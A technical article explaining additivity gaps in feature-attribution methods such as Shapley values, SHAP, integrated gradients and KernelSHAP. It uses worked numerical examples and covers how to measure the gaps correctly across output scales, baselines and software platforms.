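# Additivity gaps and unexplained remainders in feature-attribution explanations

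## What an additive explanation promises and what can be left over

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number. A feature can be a column of a table, a pixel of an image or a word of a sentence. The number, called an attribution or contribution, represents how far that feature moved the prediction up or down.

An additive explanation adds a condition on the numbers taken together. Start from a baseline value, add every contribution, and the total should be the model's output. Write f(x) for the prediction on input x, φ₀ for the baseline value and φᵢ for the contribution of feature i. The condition is then f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ, and it is known as the additivity property. Whatever breaks it is the additivity gap:

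r = f(x) − φ₀ − Σφᵢ

The gap is positive when the contributions sum to less than the output and negative when they sum to more. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat additivity as a sanity check that a method's accounting is reasonably comprehensive. They think it matters most when people use the score as a number and not just to pick the top label, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data.

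### Where the counting starts

Additive explanations include a baseline value because the whole output cannot, in general, be divided among the features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) contains a short proof of this. If a model returns the same nonzero number c for every input, no feature affects the output, so any sensible method gives every feature a contribution of zero. Those zeros cannot add up to c, but a baseline value φ₀ equal to c accounts for the whole output.

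The user chooses the baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, say it is usually either the model's average output or its output for a neutral input, such as an empty string for a text classifier. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users ask what they want to measure differences against. For images of handwritten digits, they used all zeros because that is the images' background. For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four letters or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence.

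### One prediction, split three ways

Consider a toy model that predicts a delivery time in minutes from two yes-or-no features. Feature a is 1 if it is raining and b is 1 at rush hour:

f = 10 + 2a + 3b + 4ab

Suppose a model predicts that a dry, off-peak delivery takes 10 minutes. Rain alone raises the prediction to 12, rush hour alone raises it to 13, and the two together raise it to 19. Let the baseline be (0,0), dry and off-peak, so φ₀ = 10. An explanation of the prediction for (1,1), rain and rush hour together, then has to account for 9 additional minutes. Rain alone adds 2 and rush hour alone adds 3, but the other 4 appear only when both are present. A method that gives one number per feature has to assign those 4 minutes to one or both features or leave them out.

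The simplest method starts at the baseline and switches on one feature at a time. Rain raises the prediction from 10 to 12 minutes and rush hour raises it from 10 to 13, so their contributions are 2 and 3. These add up to 5 of the 9 minutes to be explained, which leaves a gap of +4, or about 44%. The method never switches on both features together, so it misses the 4 minutes they add jointly.

One can also work backwards from the input and remove one feature at a time. Without the rain the prediction falls from 19 to 13, so rain gets 6. Without the rush hour it falls from 19 to 12, so rush hour gets 7. The contributions now add up to 13, but there are only 9 minutes to explain, so the gap is −4. Removing either feature also removes the 4 minutes they add jointly, so the method counts those minutes twice. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, a survey of this branch of game theory, notes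 the same problem: giving each player what the group would lose without them generally does not add up to what the group has.

Removing features one at a time can also undershoot. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small saturating network whose output is 1 when either or both of two inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. When both are on, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both contributions are 0 and the gap is +1, the entire output. Switching the inputs on one at a time from zero gives contributions of 1 and 1, and a gap of −1. In general, for two features, the gap from adding one at a time equals the joint effect, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), and the gap from removing one at a time equals the negative of the joint effect. The joint effect is 4 in the delivery model and −1 in the saturating network.

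The third method, the Shapley value, averages over the orders in which the features could arrive.

| Method | Rain (a) | Rush hour (b) | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one at a time to the baseline | 2 | 3 | 5 | +4 |
| Remove one at a time from the input | 6 | 7 | 13 | −4 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

### The Shapley value and the value function

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The game is a function v that gives the worth v(S) of every possible group S, with v = 0 for the empty group. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put the definition in a form that is easy to calculate with. Line the players up in a random order, every order being equally likely, and let Pᵢ be the set of players ahead of player i. The value to player i is the expected amount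 that i adds on arrival:

φᵢ = E[ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ]

The same thing as a sum over groups is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of players, the sum runs over all groups S that leave out i, and s is the size of S. The factorials simply count how many of the d! orders put exactly the members of S ahead of i.

The delivery model has two possible orders. If rain arrives first, the prediction goes 10, 12, 19, so rain adds 2 and rush hour adds 7. If rush hour arrives first, the prediction goes 10, 13, 19, so rush hour adds 3 and rain adds 6. The averages are 4 for rain and 5 for rush hour, so each feature gets its own effect plus half of the joint 4 minutes. The gap is zero because the steps in each order lead from the baseline to the full prediction with nothing skipped or repeated. They total 9 in both orders, so the two averages also add up to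 9.

Applying this to a model requires a value function, which is the rule that defines v(S) when the players are features. Models generally require all their inputs, so "the prediction when only the rain is known" has no obvious meaning without such a rule. The delivery example uses what Merrick and Taly call a single-reference game, in which features in S keep their actual values, the others take their baseline values, and v(S) is the resulting output minus the baseline output. Other value functions average the model's output over data for the missing features.

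The choice of value function can change the contributions without creating an additivity gap. Merrick and Taly show this with a toy hiring model that recommends every male applicant and ignores everything else, including lifting ability. In their data, 90% of applicants are male, and so are all the good lifters. The model's output is 1 for a man who lifts well and 0.9 on average across applicants, which leaves 0.1 to explain. If the value function fills in the unknown feature independently of the known one, being male gets 0.1 and lifting gets 0. If it conditions on the known feature, each feature gets 0.05, because knowing that an applicant lifts well implies that he is male. Both pairs sum to 0.1. The second is defensible as a description of the data, but it misleads about the model because it credits a feature the model never uses.

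Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, trace the use of Shapley's idea on individual predictions to work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that came before the now-standard version. That version is due to Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who called it SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They observed that six existing methods all produce an explanation of the same form,

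g(z) = φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ

where each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They then proved that, once the value function is fixed, only the Shapley values combine this form with three properties. One of the three is the additivity property. Another gives an absent feature a contribution of zero. The last forbids a feature's contribution to fall when the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are.

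An explanation can have the additive form and still leave a gap. Lundberg and Lee's definition of the form requires only that the sum approximate the output, and exactness is a separate requirement. LIME, which fits a small linear model to the real model's behaviour near one input, always has the additive form, but with its usual settings its contributions need not sum to the real model's output. Merrick and Taly, however, include exactness in their definition of additive attributions, so whether a set of contributions with a gap counts as "additive" depends on the definition.

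### One property, many names

Several research communities arrived at the additivity property separately. Sarpong and Commey treat the resulting names as versions of one requirement.

| Name | Where it is current | What the contributions must add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Cooperative game theory | The worth of the group of all players |
| Local accuracy | SHAP | The output, once φ₀ is included |
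| Completeness | Integrated gradients, which sums a model's gradients along a path from baseline to input | The output minus the baseline output |
| Summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues | The output minus the output on the reference input |
| Conservation | Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through a network layer by layer | The output itself, so the baseline value is in effect zero |

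The term "additivity" can mislead readers who know it from game theory. In Hart's list of Shapley's axioms, efficiency means that the values add up to the total, while additivity means that the value of the sum of two games is the sum of their values. Applied to models, additivity means that when two models are added together, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in the two models. This property is useful for combining models, but the gap r concerns a single prediction.

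The leftover amount has no settled name either. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) calls it "completeness error". *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses "completeness delta" and subtracts the output difference from the sum, so the delivery model's +4 would appear as −4. The "completeness gap" in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) is an absolute value. For images, it compares the sum with the model's average output over noisy copies of the picture, so closing the gap does not quite account for the prediction on the picture itself. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) covers explanations computed on a substitute for the real model and uses two terms, "additivity error" for the mismatch with the substitute's output and "attribution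 error" for the mismatch with the real model's output. The additivity error can be zero even when the attribution error is large.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) uses "gap" in the sense most likely to mislead, for the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, f(x) − φ₀. This is the amount the contributions are meant to explain. With (0,0) as the only background input, the delivery example has a gap of 9 in this sense under every method, including the Shapley value, for which the additivity gap is zero. A large gap in this sense means only that the prediction is far from the average.

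### Three remainders, and the model's own error

People use "unexplained" for at least three different leftovers. The additivity gap is only the first of them.

The second is the interaction remainder, which is behaviour of the model that no set of one-number-per-feature contributions can reproduce. The Shapley values 4 and 5 bring the delivery model's gap to zero, but if someone uses them to predict the other cases, they give 14 minutes for rain alone, when the model gives 12, and 15 minutes for rush hour alone, when it gives 13. No other pair of numbers would fix this, because those two cases require contributions of 2 and 3, while the wet rush hour requires contributions that add up to 9. A different model, 10 + 4a + 5b, has the same Shapley explanation for (1,1), and for that model the two numbers are right in all four cases. A reader can't tell from the explanation alone which of the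 two models produced it.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares two models with three features, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. Both output 3 at (1,1,1), and when the features are independent and average zero, every Shapley value is 1 in both. Yet at that point, increasing x₂ slightly changes the second model's output twice as fast as increasing x₁. Game theorists call a game "inessential" when each player's contribution is the same whichever group they join. Only the first model yields an inessential game. Kumar and colleagues propose the Shapley residual to measure how far a game is from being inessential.

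The third leftover, the undisplayed remainder, comes from how the explanation is presented. Suppose the delivery app computes both Shapley values but lists only the larger one, "rush hour: +5". A customer who adds 5 to the baseline gets 15 minutes, 4 short of the prediction. Those 4 minutes are the other feature's contribution, which the app didn't display. Shortened charts routinely leave out contributions this way.

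The model's prediction error, y − f(x), where y is the actual outcome, is separate from all three. If the van takes 23 minutes, the model was wrong by 4. The example's figures make all four quantities equal 4, but in practice, too, a shortfall comes with no indication of which kind it is, and the remedies have little in common.

| Leftover | In the delivery example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
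| Additivity gap | 4 minutes when adding one feature at a time | A method whose contributions add up |
| Interaction remainder | The 4 minutes that need rain and rush hour together | A separate term for the pair, or a model without one |
| Undisplayed remainder | Rain's Shapley value of 4, missing from the list | A longer list, or a line for "everything else" |
| Prediction error | 4 minutes late | A better model |

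You can't infer the prediction error from an additivity gap of zero. The sum 10 + 4 + 5 = 19 matches the model's prediction exactly even though the van took 23 minutes, and it would match whatever the actual time. It is harder to tell whether an odd-looking contribution comes from a fault in the attribution method or accurately reflects a faulty model. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish these two cases from each other, or either one from side effects of altering the input, so they judged methods by stated properties, including completeness.

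## Measuring the gap on the right output, baseline and scale

Calculating the additivity gap takes only subtraction, but the prediction, the baseline value and the contributions all have to refer to the same output of the same model. If they don't, the result looks like a fault in the explanation when the fault lies in the measurement. A sound calculation goes in this order:

1. Fix the one number that the explanation is about. A classifier offers several for every row of data, such as a raw score and a probability for each class.
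2. Take the baseline value for that same number, in the same units.
3. Add up all the contributions for the row, including any that a chart leaves out.
4. Run the model on the same row, then subtract the baseline value and the sum from its output.
5. If readers need other units, convert the totals after subtracting, and never the separate contributions.

Software defaults can cause errors in step 1. The documentation for SHAP, the software package for Shapley-based explanations, warns that f(x) is not necessarily what the model's own prediction functions return. By default, SHAP uses log-odds to explain a two-class model built with XGBoost, a library for ensembles of decision trees. It uses probabilities to explain a random forest classifier from the scikit-learn library, with one baseline value per class. Code that checks the gap correctly for one of these models can therefore give a wrong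 result for the other.

The maintainers also require contributions and predictions to come from the same rows in the same order. Suppose two rows have outputs of 1 and −2, a shared baseline value of −3, and contributions that sum to 4 and 1, so both gaps are zero. If someone swaps the two predictions, the gaps become −3 and +3. Their average is still zero because reordering the rows changes neither total, so averaging signed gaps can never reveal this mistake.

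Some tools explain a converted copy of a model rather than the original. In an example of loading a tree model by hand, SHAP's maintainers first confirm that the copy reproduces the original's predictions, then compare the contributions with the original's output. Comparing them only with the copy's output would miss conversion errors.

### Margins and probabilities

Many two-class models compute a margin m, which can be any number, and convert it to a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The margin is the log-odds of that probability, ln(p/(1 − p)). Equal changes in the margin produce unequal changes in probability, so contributions that add up on one scale generally do not add up on the other.

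Take a baseline value of −3 and two contributions of +2 each, all in log-odds. The model's output is 1. The gap is 1 − (−3) − 4 = 0, so the explanation is exact. Converting the running totals gives:

| Total so far | Margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −3 | 0.047 |
| Baseline and one contribution | −1 | 0.269 |
| Baseline and both contributions | 1 | 0.731 |

The probability rises by 0.684 in all. Adding +2 to the baseline raises it from 0.047 to 0.269, or by about 0.222, and doubling that rise gives 0.443. The remaining 0.241, or 35% of the total, is an artifact of converting each contribution separately. Whichever contribution is added second raises the probability by 0.462, more than twice as much as the first, because the logistic curve is steepest around a probability of one half. As in the delivery example, adding each feature on its own misses the joint effect, but here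 the curve alone creates that effect.

A cruder mistake is to subtract log-odds from a probability. In the example, this gives 0.731 − (−3) − 4 = −0.269, which is meaningless in either unit.

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on networked devices, corrects a mix-up of this kind. It first tested the explanations of an XGBoost model in probabilities, but the test was invalid because the contributions add up in log-odds. The study then repeated the test on the model's log-odds outputs, or margins, for 50 rows. The average absolute gap was 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ and the largest was 4.3 × 10⁻⁶.

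Converting the totals to probabilities shrank the average gap to 3.1 × 10⁻⁸. This is a reason to subtract the totals before converting them. The slope of the logistic curve is never more than a quarter, so a gap in probability is at most a quarter of the gap in margin, and much smaller where the curve is flat. If a model's margin is 6 and the explanation adds up to 5, one unit of log-odds is missing, but the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.993.

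Contributions in probability units require a new calculation with the probability as f(x), since, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out, no simple adjustment makes Shapley values account exactly for a non-linear transformation of the output. For example, if the two contributions above were +3 and +1, and the margin were a plain sum of the two effects, splitting the 0.684 rise in probability in the ratio 3 to 1 would give 0.513 and 0.171. The Shapley values of the probability are instead 0.532 and 0.151, though both pairs would pass an additivity check.

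Which output to explain depends partly on the purpose. People usually see and act on probabilities, but *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) argues for log-odds when a model is very confident. If two cues both support a prediction, removing one may lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so both cues look weak when their contributions are measured in probability. The paper proposes computing the contributions from log-odds instead, which can be done with the outputs already collected for the probability version, without running the model again. Each version has its own total to match, so a sum from one can't be used to check for a gap in the other.

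With more than two classes, recovering one class's probability requires the raw scores of all the classes. The usual conversion, softmax, exponentiates every score and divides each result by their sum. If three classes score 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.665, whereas applying the two-class formula to its score alone would give 0.881. Recovering the 0.665 from the explanations therefore requires the baseline values and contributions for all three classes.

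### A baseline in the same units

A less obvious mismatch arises because converting the average margin to a probability doesn't generally give the average probability. For example, two background rows with margins of −5 and −1 have an average margin of −3, which converts to a probability of 0.047. Their individual probabilities are 0.007 and 0.269, which average 0.138, and that converts back to a margin of −1.83. Someone who converts the average probability shown on a dashboard would therefore use −1.83 as the baseline instead of −3. In the worked example above, they would find a gap of −1.17 where there is none.

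A June 2022 version of DataRobot's *SHAP reference* could lead readers to use the wrong baseline. It gives the sum of the contributions as logit(prob) − logit(prob₀), where logit means log-odds and prob₀ is the training average of the model's predictions. If the explainer's baseline is the average margin, the equation holds only when prob₀ is that margin converted to a probability. It is safest to take the baseline value from the explainer's own output.

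### Offsets, exposures and caps

Software may also change a prediction after the stage that the explanation covers. The 2026 version of DataRobot's *SHAP reference* describes three such changes and explains how to rebuild the final prediction. An offset is an amount added to the margin, such as an adjustment an insurer has already fixed. An exposure multiplies the converted prediction, for instance to scale a yearly claim rate to a six-month policy. A cap keeps the prediction within a permitted range, such as zero and above. DataRobot computes contributions as if every offset were 0 and every exposure 1, so neither receives a contribution.

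For explainers designed for a particular type of model, DataRobot's contributions are in margin units. To reconstruct the prediction, one adds the contributions to the baseline value and the offset, applies the inverse of the model's link function to convert the total out of margin units, multiplies by the exposure and then applies the cap. The inverse is the exponential for a logarithmic link and the logistic function for a logit link.

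Suppose a claims model with a logarithmic link has a baseline value of −2, contributions that sum to 0.5, an offset of 0.2 and an exposure of half a year. The margin is −2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = −1.3. Its exponential is 0.273, so the model predicts half of that, or 0.136 claims. A user who forgot the offset and exposure would calculate exp(−1.5) = 0.223 and report a false gap of −0.087.

DataRobot's other explainer, which works with any model by permuting features, gives contributions in the units of the prediction. For a logarithmic link, the calculation becomes (baseline + contributions) × exposure × e^offset. In the claims example that is 0.223 × 0.5 × 1.221, again 0.136. For a logit link, the user has to convert the summed probability to log-odds, add the offset, and convert the result back to a probability. DataRobot uses the type-specific explainers for tree ensembles, Keras neural networks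 and linear models, and the permutation explainer for models containing steps that those do not support. Anyone comparing models on the platform may therefore need both calculations.

A capped output doesn't reveal the original value. If the output rebuilt from the contributions is −0.4 and the platform reports 0, applying the cap to the rebuilt output gives a match, but a rebuilt output of −4 would match equally well. Where the software gives access to the uncapped output, the gap should be measured against that. Otherwise, it makes sense to count the capped rows separately, because a match on those rows is weak evidence.

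### Signed, absolute and relative gaps

The signed gap r gives the size and direction of a mismatch, while the absolute gap |r| gives only its size. Both are in the units of the output, which makes them hard to compare across models, so people divide them by another quantity to make that comparison.

BigQuery ML, Google's service for running machine learning inside a database, reports a relative gap with each explained prediction. Google Cloud's *The ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT function* defines it as

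approximation_error = |prediction_value − baseline_prediction_value − Σ feature_attributions| / |prediction_value − baseline_prediction_value|

In BigQuery, the prediction value for classifiers is in log-odds. The baseline is the intercept for a linear model and the expected output over the training data for a tree ensemble. The column that reports the gap is 0 for exact methods. According to Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview*, linear models, logistic regression and tree ensembles get exact Shapley values by default, while deep neural networks get integrated gradients, an approximation, so non-zero gaps should mainly appear for neural networks. Recomputing the gap requires requesting every feature, because the explanation function lists only five by default.

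The denominator is the weak point of this measure. Hold the absolute gap at 0.01 and let the output approach the baseline:

| Output minus baseline | Relative gap |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 100% |
| 0 | Undefined |

The explanation is no worse in the lower rows than in the top one. Features can have large effects even when the output is close to the baseline, since contributions of about +2 and −2 would cancel. Dividing by the sum of the absolute contributions, here about 4, would give 0.25% in every row, but the result would no longer be comparable with BigQuery's.

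Google Cloud's guide for Vertex AI, its platform for custom models, uses the figure 0.05 in two checks that test different things. One checks the reported approximation error, which for integrated gradients comes from comparing the summed contributions with the difference between the output and the baseline output. If this error exceeds 0.05, Google Cloud suggests using more integration steps or sampled feature orders, or trying different baselines.

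The other check uses only the difference between the output and the baseline output, not the contributions. Google Cloud says the user may need a different baseline if that difference is *below* 0.05. A prediction can fail this check even when its additivity gap is zero. The check can warn that a relative gap may be unstable, but it depends on the units. A difference of 0.05 is five percentage points for a probability and five cents for a house price in dollars. Some predictions really are close to the baseline output, and replacing the baseline to enlarge the difference changes what the explanation is about.

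Google Cloud gives no reason for choosing 0.05 in either check. The approximation-error threshold may come from Sundararajan and colleagues, who found that in practice 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate integrated gradients within 5%. They advised developers to check the sum and add steps if it was off. They didn't argue that a 5% error is harmless or test whether it is.

### Choosing a tolerance

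For a method that is exact in theory, the tolerance only has to allow for rounding. Many tree explainers return their results in single precision. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, put the rounding unit of that format at about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and conclude that improvements far below 10⁻⁷ are not reliably observable. The unit is relative to the size of the number, so for a house price of $300,000 it is nearly two cents.

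A fixed tolerance can be too strict for one model and too loose for another. In an example with a hand-loaded tree model, SHAP's maintainers require the largest absolute gap over all rows to be below 10⁻⁴. That leaves ample room for rounding when outputs are around 1, but it could reject a good explanation when the outputs are house prices in dollars, computed in single precision. A better rule scales the tolerance to the largest number in the sum, which may be a contribution if large positive and negative contributions cancel.

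Double precision lowers the error floor by an amount that depends on the model. In *QuadraSHAP*, Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) tested an exact method on four families of models with 1,000 features. Errors in the contributions levelled off near 10⁻¹⁶ for one family and between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹² for the others, where the calculation involved larger intermediate products and more cancellation.

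If a supposedly exact method leaves a gap well above rounding error, it is a mistake to loosen the tolerance until the test passes. Wettenstein and colleagues used a violation of additivity to detect that the standard algorithm for trees became unstable on one demanding image model once the trees were more than 32 levels deep.

Approximate methods need a different standard, because their gaps can be far larger than rounding error even when nothing has gone wrong. A sensible one is the smallest contribution that readers will take seriously. If the output is 4 units above the baseline, a 5% gap is 0.2 units, which is twice the contribution of a feature listed at +0.1. The same gap would matter much less if the smallest contribution shown were +1.

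Published limits vary widely, partly because they divide by different things:

| Where the limit appears | What it measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP's tree-loading example | Largest absolute gap over all rows | Below 10⁻⁴ |
| DataRobot, 2022 | Gap relative to the model's predictions | Warning below 1%, error above |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI guide | Approximation error | Consider changes above 0.05 |
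| *Explainable AI for Trees* | Root-mean-square gap divided by root-mean-square output | Full score below 10⁻⁶, 0.90 up to 0.01, 0.75 up to 0.05, then lower |

Suppose a model's average house price is $300,000, it predicts $310,000 for one house, and the gap is $3,000. The gap is just under 1% of the prediction, so DataRobot's 2022 rule would have allowed the explanation with a warning. BigQuery's formula divides the gap by the $10,000 difference that the features are supposed to explain, which gives 30%. The second figure is more informative for judging an explanation, because a large average shouldn't make a poor account of the difference look good.

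DataRobot's rule was to withhold the contributions if the gap exceeded 1%. It made an exception for neural networks with certain activation functions, showing their contributions with a warning even if they missed the total by a wide margin. The 2026 version of the page no longer contains the rule.

### Summarising many rows

A single row can pass by luck, and an average over many rows can hide how the gaps are distributed. If one explainer is off by 0.01 on each of 1,000 rows, and another is exact on 990 of them and off by 1 on the other ten, both have a mean absolute gap of 0.01. But the second would occasionally give its user a very bad explanation. The largest gap (0.01 versus 1) and the median gap (0.01 versus 0) show the difference.

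*Explainable AI for Trees* reports the root mean square of the gaps over 100 predictions, which gives large gaps more weight. In the example, this is 0.01 for the uniform explainer and 0.1 for the erratic one. Mohammadi and colleagues use the worst gap when they compare explainers on very deep forests, for which they have no independent correct values. Attributions from any exact implementation should add up to within rounding on every row, so one bad row shows that something is wrong. For an approximate method, the maximum is less decisive because it tends to grow with the number of rows tested. A high percentile or the share of rows above the tolerance is easier to compare.

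The signed mean is still worth reporting beside these figures. If every row is off by about +0.2, the signed mean is also about +0.2, whereas random errors of that size would largely cancel. Relative gaps should be reported with the number of rows whose output was too close to the baseline for a usable ratio, because dropping those rows changes the summary.

A test on a small number of rows can miss a rare fault. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* used 50 rows. If a fault affects 1% of rows at random, a test of that size has about a 60% chance of including no affected rows. With 300 rows, the chance falls to about 5%. Faults often aren't spread at random, so it also helps to draw rows from each class and from the extremes of the model's output.

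## How Shapley-value methods make the sum match

Shapley values add up because of the way they are defined, and the proof is short. Put the d features in any order and switch them on one at a time. Let Sₖ be the set of the first k features, so that S₀ is empty and S_d contains them all. The k-th feature to arrive adds v(Sₖ) − v(Sₖ₋₁), and the steps total

[v(S₁) − v(S₀)] + [v(S₂) − v(S₁)] + … + [v(S_d) − v(S_d₋₁)] = v(S_d) − v(S₀)

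In the sum of the steps for one ordering, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. This telescoping sum leaves the worth of all the features minus the worth of none, which is f(x) − φ₀. A Shapley explanation averages each feature's step over all orderings. Since the steps total f(x) − φ₀ in every ordering, the averages do too.

The proof requires v(Sₖ) to be the same number at the end of one step and at the start of the next, so that the intermediate values cancel. If a program re-estimates v(Sₖ) each time from new random background rows, the terms no longer cancel and a gap appears. The intermediate values don't need to be correct, because they cancel whatever they are. The orderings don't need to be equally likely either, since any weighted average of orderings has a gap of zero, as does a single ordering.

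Shapley values are hard to calculate exactly when a model has many features. With d features, the formula has 2^(d−1) terms per feature, as Mohammadi and colleagues note, which is about 537 million for 30 features. Most general-purpose methods therefore estimate the values from a sample, and they differ in what makes the sum match.

| Method | Source of the matching sum | What a small gap indicates about accuracy |
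|---|---|---|
| Sampling whole orderings | Telescoping, on every draw | Nothing |
| Sampling each feature separately | None, until someone corrects it | A little, before the correction |
| KernelSHAP | A constraint on a regression | Nothing |
| FastSHAP | A correction to a network's output | A little, before the correction |
| TreeSHAP | Exact calculation of every contribution | That the arithmetic probably worked |

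Suppose a model with three features computes f = 6x₁x₂, the baseline is (0,0,0) and the input is (1,1,1). Features 1 and 2 have a joint effect of 6, and feature 3 has no effect. If the features change from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, the output rises by 6 when the second of features 1 and 2 changes. Each of those two features changes second in half of the orderings, so the Shapley values are 3, 3 and 0.

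### Sampling whole orderings

The simplest estimator draws random orderings of the features, switches them on one at a time in each order, and averages each feature's effect on the output. With a single reference input, each ordering of d features takes d + 1 model runs and yields a contribution for every feature.

A single sampled ordering of the three-feature model gives either (0, 6, 0) or (6, 0, 0). Both have a gap of zero, and both are wrong by 3 on features 1 and 2. Averaging over n orderings reduces the error slowly. The standard error for those two features is 3/√n, or 0.3 after a hundred orderings and 0.03 after ten thousand. The gap is zero for any number of orderings, so a user can't use it to decide when to stop sampling.

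Antithetic sampling, a common refinement, also runs each ordering in reverse. Here, averaging one ordering and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values, (3, 3, 0). This works for any model whose joint effects involve only pairs of features, because each pair's joint effect goes to one feature in the ordering and to the other in the reverse. If three or more features act together, the result may not be exact.

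Some implementations draw a new background row for each ordering. The contributions in each ordering then sum to f(x) minus the model's output on that row, so the averaged contributions sum to f(x) minus the average output on the rows drawn. A user who takes φ₀ from the full background data will find a small gap. This gap is sampling error in the baseline value and doesn't measure how accurately the method divided the total among the features.

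### Sampling each feature separately

The older method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which Lundberg and Lee call Shapley sampling values, makes a separate estimate for every feature:

φ̂ᵢ = (1/m) Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

The sum is over m random orderings drawn for feature i alone, and P is the set of features ahead of i in each ordering. Each draw takes two model runs and yields one step, so when there are many features, the method needs almost twice as many runs per step as going through whole orderings.

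Because different features use different orderings, one feature's step need not start where another's ends, so the estimates can leave a gap. The gap equals minus the sum of the estimation errors. If the draws are independent, its variance is the sum of the variances of the estimates. With 100 draws per feature in the three-feature model, features 1 and 2 each have a standard error of 0.3, and the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.42.

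A large gap of this sort means that at least one estimate is bad. A small gap is weaker evidence that the estimates are good, because errors can cancel. Suppose each feature has its own four draws. Feature 1 arrives after feature 2 in one of its draws, and feature 2 arrives after feature 1 in three of its own. The estimates are 1.5 and 4.5, each wrong by half the true value, but the gap is zero.

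*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a related formula from the game theorist Guillermo Owen. The method switches on each of the other features with probability t, estimates what feature i adds, and averages over t from 0 to 1. These estimates don't telescope either. In the delivery model, if both features use the same random set, their contributions sum to 5, 9 or 13 minutes depending on the set, and average 9 minutes over many sets.

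### Sharing out the gap

Since the correct total is known, it is tempting to remove the gap by adjusting the contributions. The plainest rule gives every feature an equal share:

φ̂ᵢ ← φ̂ᵢ + r/d

FastSHAP trains a neural network to produce all the contributions for an input in a single pass, so each explanation takes very little compute after training. The network's outputs are not guaranteed to add up to f(x) − φ₀, so FastSHAP adds an equal share of the shortfall to each.

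In the three-feature model, adding each feature to the baseline by itself gives contributions of 0, 0 and 0, because neither feature 1 nor feature 2 has any effect alone. This leaves a gap of 6. Splitting the gap equally gives contributions of 2, 2 and 2, which pass any additivity check but credit feature 3 with a third of a prediction it did not affect.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Gap |
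|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| After an equal split | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The rule is still justified, because an equal split always lowers the total squared error by exactly r²/d. Here the correction changes the errors from 3, 3 and 0 to 1, 1 and 2, so the total squared error falls from 18 to 6, a drop of 6²/3 = 12. The explanation as a whole improves, but feature 3's contribution, which was correct, is now off by 2. Which of these matters more depends on whether anyone will read feature 3's number by itself.

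For estimates sampled separately, a better rule uses the sampling variance σᵢ² of each one:

φ̂ᵢ ← φ̂ᵢ + r × σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

Feature 3 adds exactly 0 in every ordering, so its estimate has no variance and variance weighting gives it none of the gap. If the estimates are 1.5, 3 and 0, the gap is 1.5. An equal split gives 2, 3.5 and 0.5. Weighting by the true variances, which are the same for features 1 and 2, gives 2.25, 3.75 and 0. These values are closer to the true ones overall, though feature 2 still moves away from 3, which was already correct.

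Neither rule can fix the one-at-a-time contributions. Their gap comes from a joint effect that the method never observed, and contributions of 0, 0 and 0 don't show which features were responsible. It is worth recording r before applying any correction, because the corrected contributions no longer show the gap.

### KernelSHAP's constraint

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP itself, estimates all the contributions together. It evaluates a number of coalitions, meaning sets of features that keep their actual values, and fits a linear model to the results. The contributions are the numbers that minimise

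Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − Σφᵢ ]²

where the inner sum covers the features in S. The weight of a coalition of size s is

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d,s) × s × (d − s) ]

and C(d,s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty coalition and the full one, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The fit therefore has to pass exactly through both, which fixes the baseline value and forces the contributions to add up to f(x) − φ₀. Software can't compute with infinite weights, so in practice, Lundberg and Lee explain, one uses the two constraints to eliminate two unknowns before fitting. The last feature then receives whatever the others leave over.

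*RelShap* (2026) writes the same regression in a form that makes the constraint easier to see. Every feature starts with an equal share of the total, (f(x) − φ₀)/d, so the gap is zero before the program evaluates any coalition. The regression then fits only adjustments that sum to zero, so the gap stays at zero.

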